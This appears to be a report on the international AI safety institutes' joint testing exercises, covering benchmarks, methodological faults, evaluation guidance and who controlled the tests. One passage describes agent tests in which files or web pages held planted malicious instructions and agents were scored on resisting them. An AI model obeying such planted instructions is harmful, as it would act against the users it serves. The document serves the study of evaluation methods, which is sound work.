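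For the cybersecurity strand, the British team tested Mistral Large on two sets of tasks, a public benchmark called Cybench and one that France had developed for internal use. It made ten attempts at each task in Inspect, producing more than 130,000 transcripts. Colleagues from other institutes then analysed transcripts in the same software. The International Network said that, unlike in November, members had agreed all the prompting for this strand at the start, and that this "sped up review time". The Paris report includes no success rate for either benchmark, so outsiders can judge only how the strand was organised.

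This arrangement was better organised, but it probably saved work partly by having one team run the tests. A single team has no other scores to compare with its own, so it can miss errors like Singapore's in the pilot, which came to light because two teams' scores differed. In the languages strand, only Japan and Australia repeated any of Singapore's work, each in one language and with slightly different hosting. The members also made little further progress on interoperability, because each strand had its own platform.

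### The third exercise

The July 2025 joint test examined AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as a command line, and acts on the results over many steps. Nine Network members took part, but the United States did not. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both strands of the test.

Singapore led the test on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. One agent passed 46% of the time on average and the other 23%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two models used as judges disagreed with human markers on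 about 23% and 28% of cases.

Those pass rates are at best a rough guide to safety. An agent that could not complete an innocent task because it could not use the tools counted as a fail. Poor ability could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team found that agents sometimes resisted malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

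The UK led the cybersecurity strand, which was the closest the members came to repeating the pilot. Teams from UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and an easier benchmark called InterCode. They first ran both benchmarks with common settings to check that their set-ups matched, which had been the pilot's main question. Then they changed one setting at a time, which the pilot's teams had not done with their SQuAD2.0 prompts.

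Some of the results differ from what the pilot suggested. In the pilot, better prompting raised scores on SQuAD2.0 by up to nine points. Here, two prompts with extra instructions on reasoning did not help. Model E's success rate on InterCode fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either of them, and a statistical analysis of all the runs, using a framework built by UK AISI, found no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, since the same model solved only about 10% of Cybench. However, Seah and colleagues tried only two alternative prompts, and their margins of error were wide.

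The token limit is another example. Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens on Cybench produced almost no extra successes, because the model was mostly repeating itself. It had used up the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, which looked like the fault that had lowered Singapore's score on GSM8K. A reply cut off by the limit is a reason to rerun the test with a higher one, but it doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure.

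The test itself again had faults. A keyword search of the InterCode transcripts found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or a blocked internet connection, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task gave a file the wrong name, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. The agents might have failed many of the other tasks anyway, so these faults could explain at most 40% of Model F's failures, and probably less.

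The write-up also contains an error. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on InterCode by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. But Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F in their list of key findings and call Model E largely unaffected, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. Someone almost certainly swapped the labels. The error does little practical harm because the models are anonymous, but the UK led this strand, and the advice to tune temperature separately for each model is based on that finding.

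### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and dropped "safety" from their name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the UK would become Network Coordinator.

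The British and American governments described the work differently. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust the foundation of progress. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. CAISI had hosted the meeting, so the United States was active again after missing the third exercise.

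UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed and five open questions. The list came out in February 2026 and was the members' first product under the new name. One point, which deals with the problem raised by the three SQuAD2.0 scores, is that evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and choose prompts and settings to suit. Another is that reports should give enough detail for others to replicate the results, which the pilot's report does not. The members could not agree on how flexible a template for such reports should be.

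### Guidance that matches the pilot

As coordinator, the UK committed to leading the work to expand these points into fuller documents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the first was complete when the members met in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) wrote this document for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated tests like those in the pilot but leaves out agents, the subject of the third exercise.

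Much of the advice would have helped the three teams in 2024:

| In the pilot | Advice in the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| The American team optimised its SQuAD2.0 prompt, on questions it did not specify | Tune prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another |
| The teams recorded their settings but published few of them | Record the model version, host, code version, prompts, and model and scoring settings |
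| The teams needed logs to explain their GSM8K scores | Keep full logs, including those of any judge model |
| The teams reviewed transcripts together after their scores disagreed | Read transcripts, especially of failed runs and odd replies |
| Singapore's first GSM8K score was about seven points below Meta's | Compare early results with the developer's scores and investigate large gaps |
| The institutes discussed how to report negative results | Record the settings tried and discarded, with reasons |
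| The teams used Inspect and Moonshot | Use an established framework, such as Inspect or Moonshot |

NAAIMES cites neither the pilot nor the later exercises in its text or its 27-item bibliography, so its citations don't show that the pilot led to the guidance. It describes itself as building on existing guidance, above all a NIST draft on automated benchmarks, and refers readers to a UK AISI protocol for more on splitting the questions. Keeping tuning data apart from test data is also standard practice in machine learning and much older than the Network. The pilot may have convinced some of the people involved that this advice was worth writing down. The evidence that the pilot influenced the later exercises is stronger. Members compared the second exercise directly with the pilot, and UK AISI justified the focus of the third by quoting a lesson from earlier ones, that "small methodological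 changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

NAAIMES suggests comparing results with the developer's scores on an exploratory set of questions, which it elsewhere suggests might hold two to five. That would catch a badly broken set-up but probably not Singapore's. A model with a true success rate of 89.9% gets five out of five questions right 59% of the time, compared with 85% of the time at Meta's 96.8%. A perfect score on five questions is therefore weak evidence that the set-up is sound. NAAIMES also recommends larger validation runs before the full test, and those would be much more likely to expose the fault.

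The pilot's institutes had discussed pre-registration as a remedy. NAAIMES calls it best practice in the glossary but does not include it in the step-by-step instructions.

### Who ran the models

The main criticism of the joint tests is that a few institutes controlled them. Adan and colleagues used the reports on all three exercises to code what each member had done, which gave 29 records. The UK and Singapore led and ran models in every exercise, while Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs.

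Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test is different from having authority over it. Their main example is Kenya. In the second exercise, its staff marked replies by criteria that Singapore had turned into a marking guide. In the third, they gained influence by writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking instructions. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so the people best placed to notice errors had little control over the models. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

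An institute may have had a role that went unreported. The records also don't show whether an institute was kept from running models or chose to do something else. Canada is a rich country with a record much like Kenya's, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Their own coding also shows the work spreading:

| Exercise | Leads | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | UK, US, Singapore | The same three |
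| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | The leads and Australia |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | The leads, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU |

The number of institutes running models doubled in eight months, while the leadership hardly changed.

Before the pilot, CSIS had suggested letting the best-equipped institutes lead. There is a reasonable case for this, because waiting until all ten could run a 405-billion-parameter model would have meant no pilot in 2024.

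That argument is about who should start, though, and it gets weaker with each exercise. Apart from fairness, spreading the work has a practical benefit, because having a second team run the same test is one of the best ways to find a fault in the first team's set-up. The British-led strand of the third exercise is a good model, since the UK coordinated it while Australia and the EU ran their own tests.

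### What the members have used joint testing for

Joint tests have so far been about methods. The members warned in their second report that the results did not indicate whether a model was safe to release, and in the third exercise they withheld the models' names. Smaller groups of institutes have tested unreleased models, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two institutes have also worked together on methods, and in 2026 they produced a paper on analysing logs, which NAAIMES recommends to evaluators.

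Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had predicted much of this division in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They noted that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if it would pass the results to others, and that governments might not want to share findings on subjects like cyber-attacks. They thought methods for testing national-security risks might be best kept among countries that already shared intelligence.

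The Network has made the most progress on evaluation, where the paper called for members to share and improve their methods. The result on standards is mixed. The members have agreed guidance on testing, but the paper's first choice was agreement on what belongs in a safety framework, a company's plan for handling severe risks from its models. Neither the 2026 consensus nor the guidance addresses that. The paper also proposed a secretariat, joint funding and tiers of membership. The UK's role as coordinator is a modest version of a secretariat. The Network's public announcements mention no common fund, and it still has the same ten members.

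Adan, the lead author of the 2026 criticism, also co-wrote those proposals. The earlier paper would have given established institutes full voting rights and the leadership of working groups, and a lesser status to countries whose efforts were just beginning. Kenya might have had less formal say under that plan than it has now. But the paper also proposed joint funding to help poorer members take part. Without that funding, the institutes that already had computing power and staff were always likely to run most of the tests.

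The members published three exercises in nine months but have not published another in more than a year. Adan and colleagues found no fourth by October 2026, and none appears to have come out since. UK AISI expects the members' next guidance to focus on agents.
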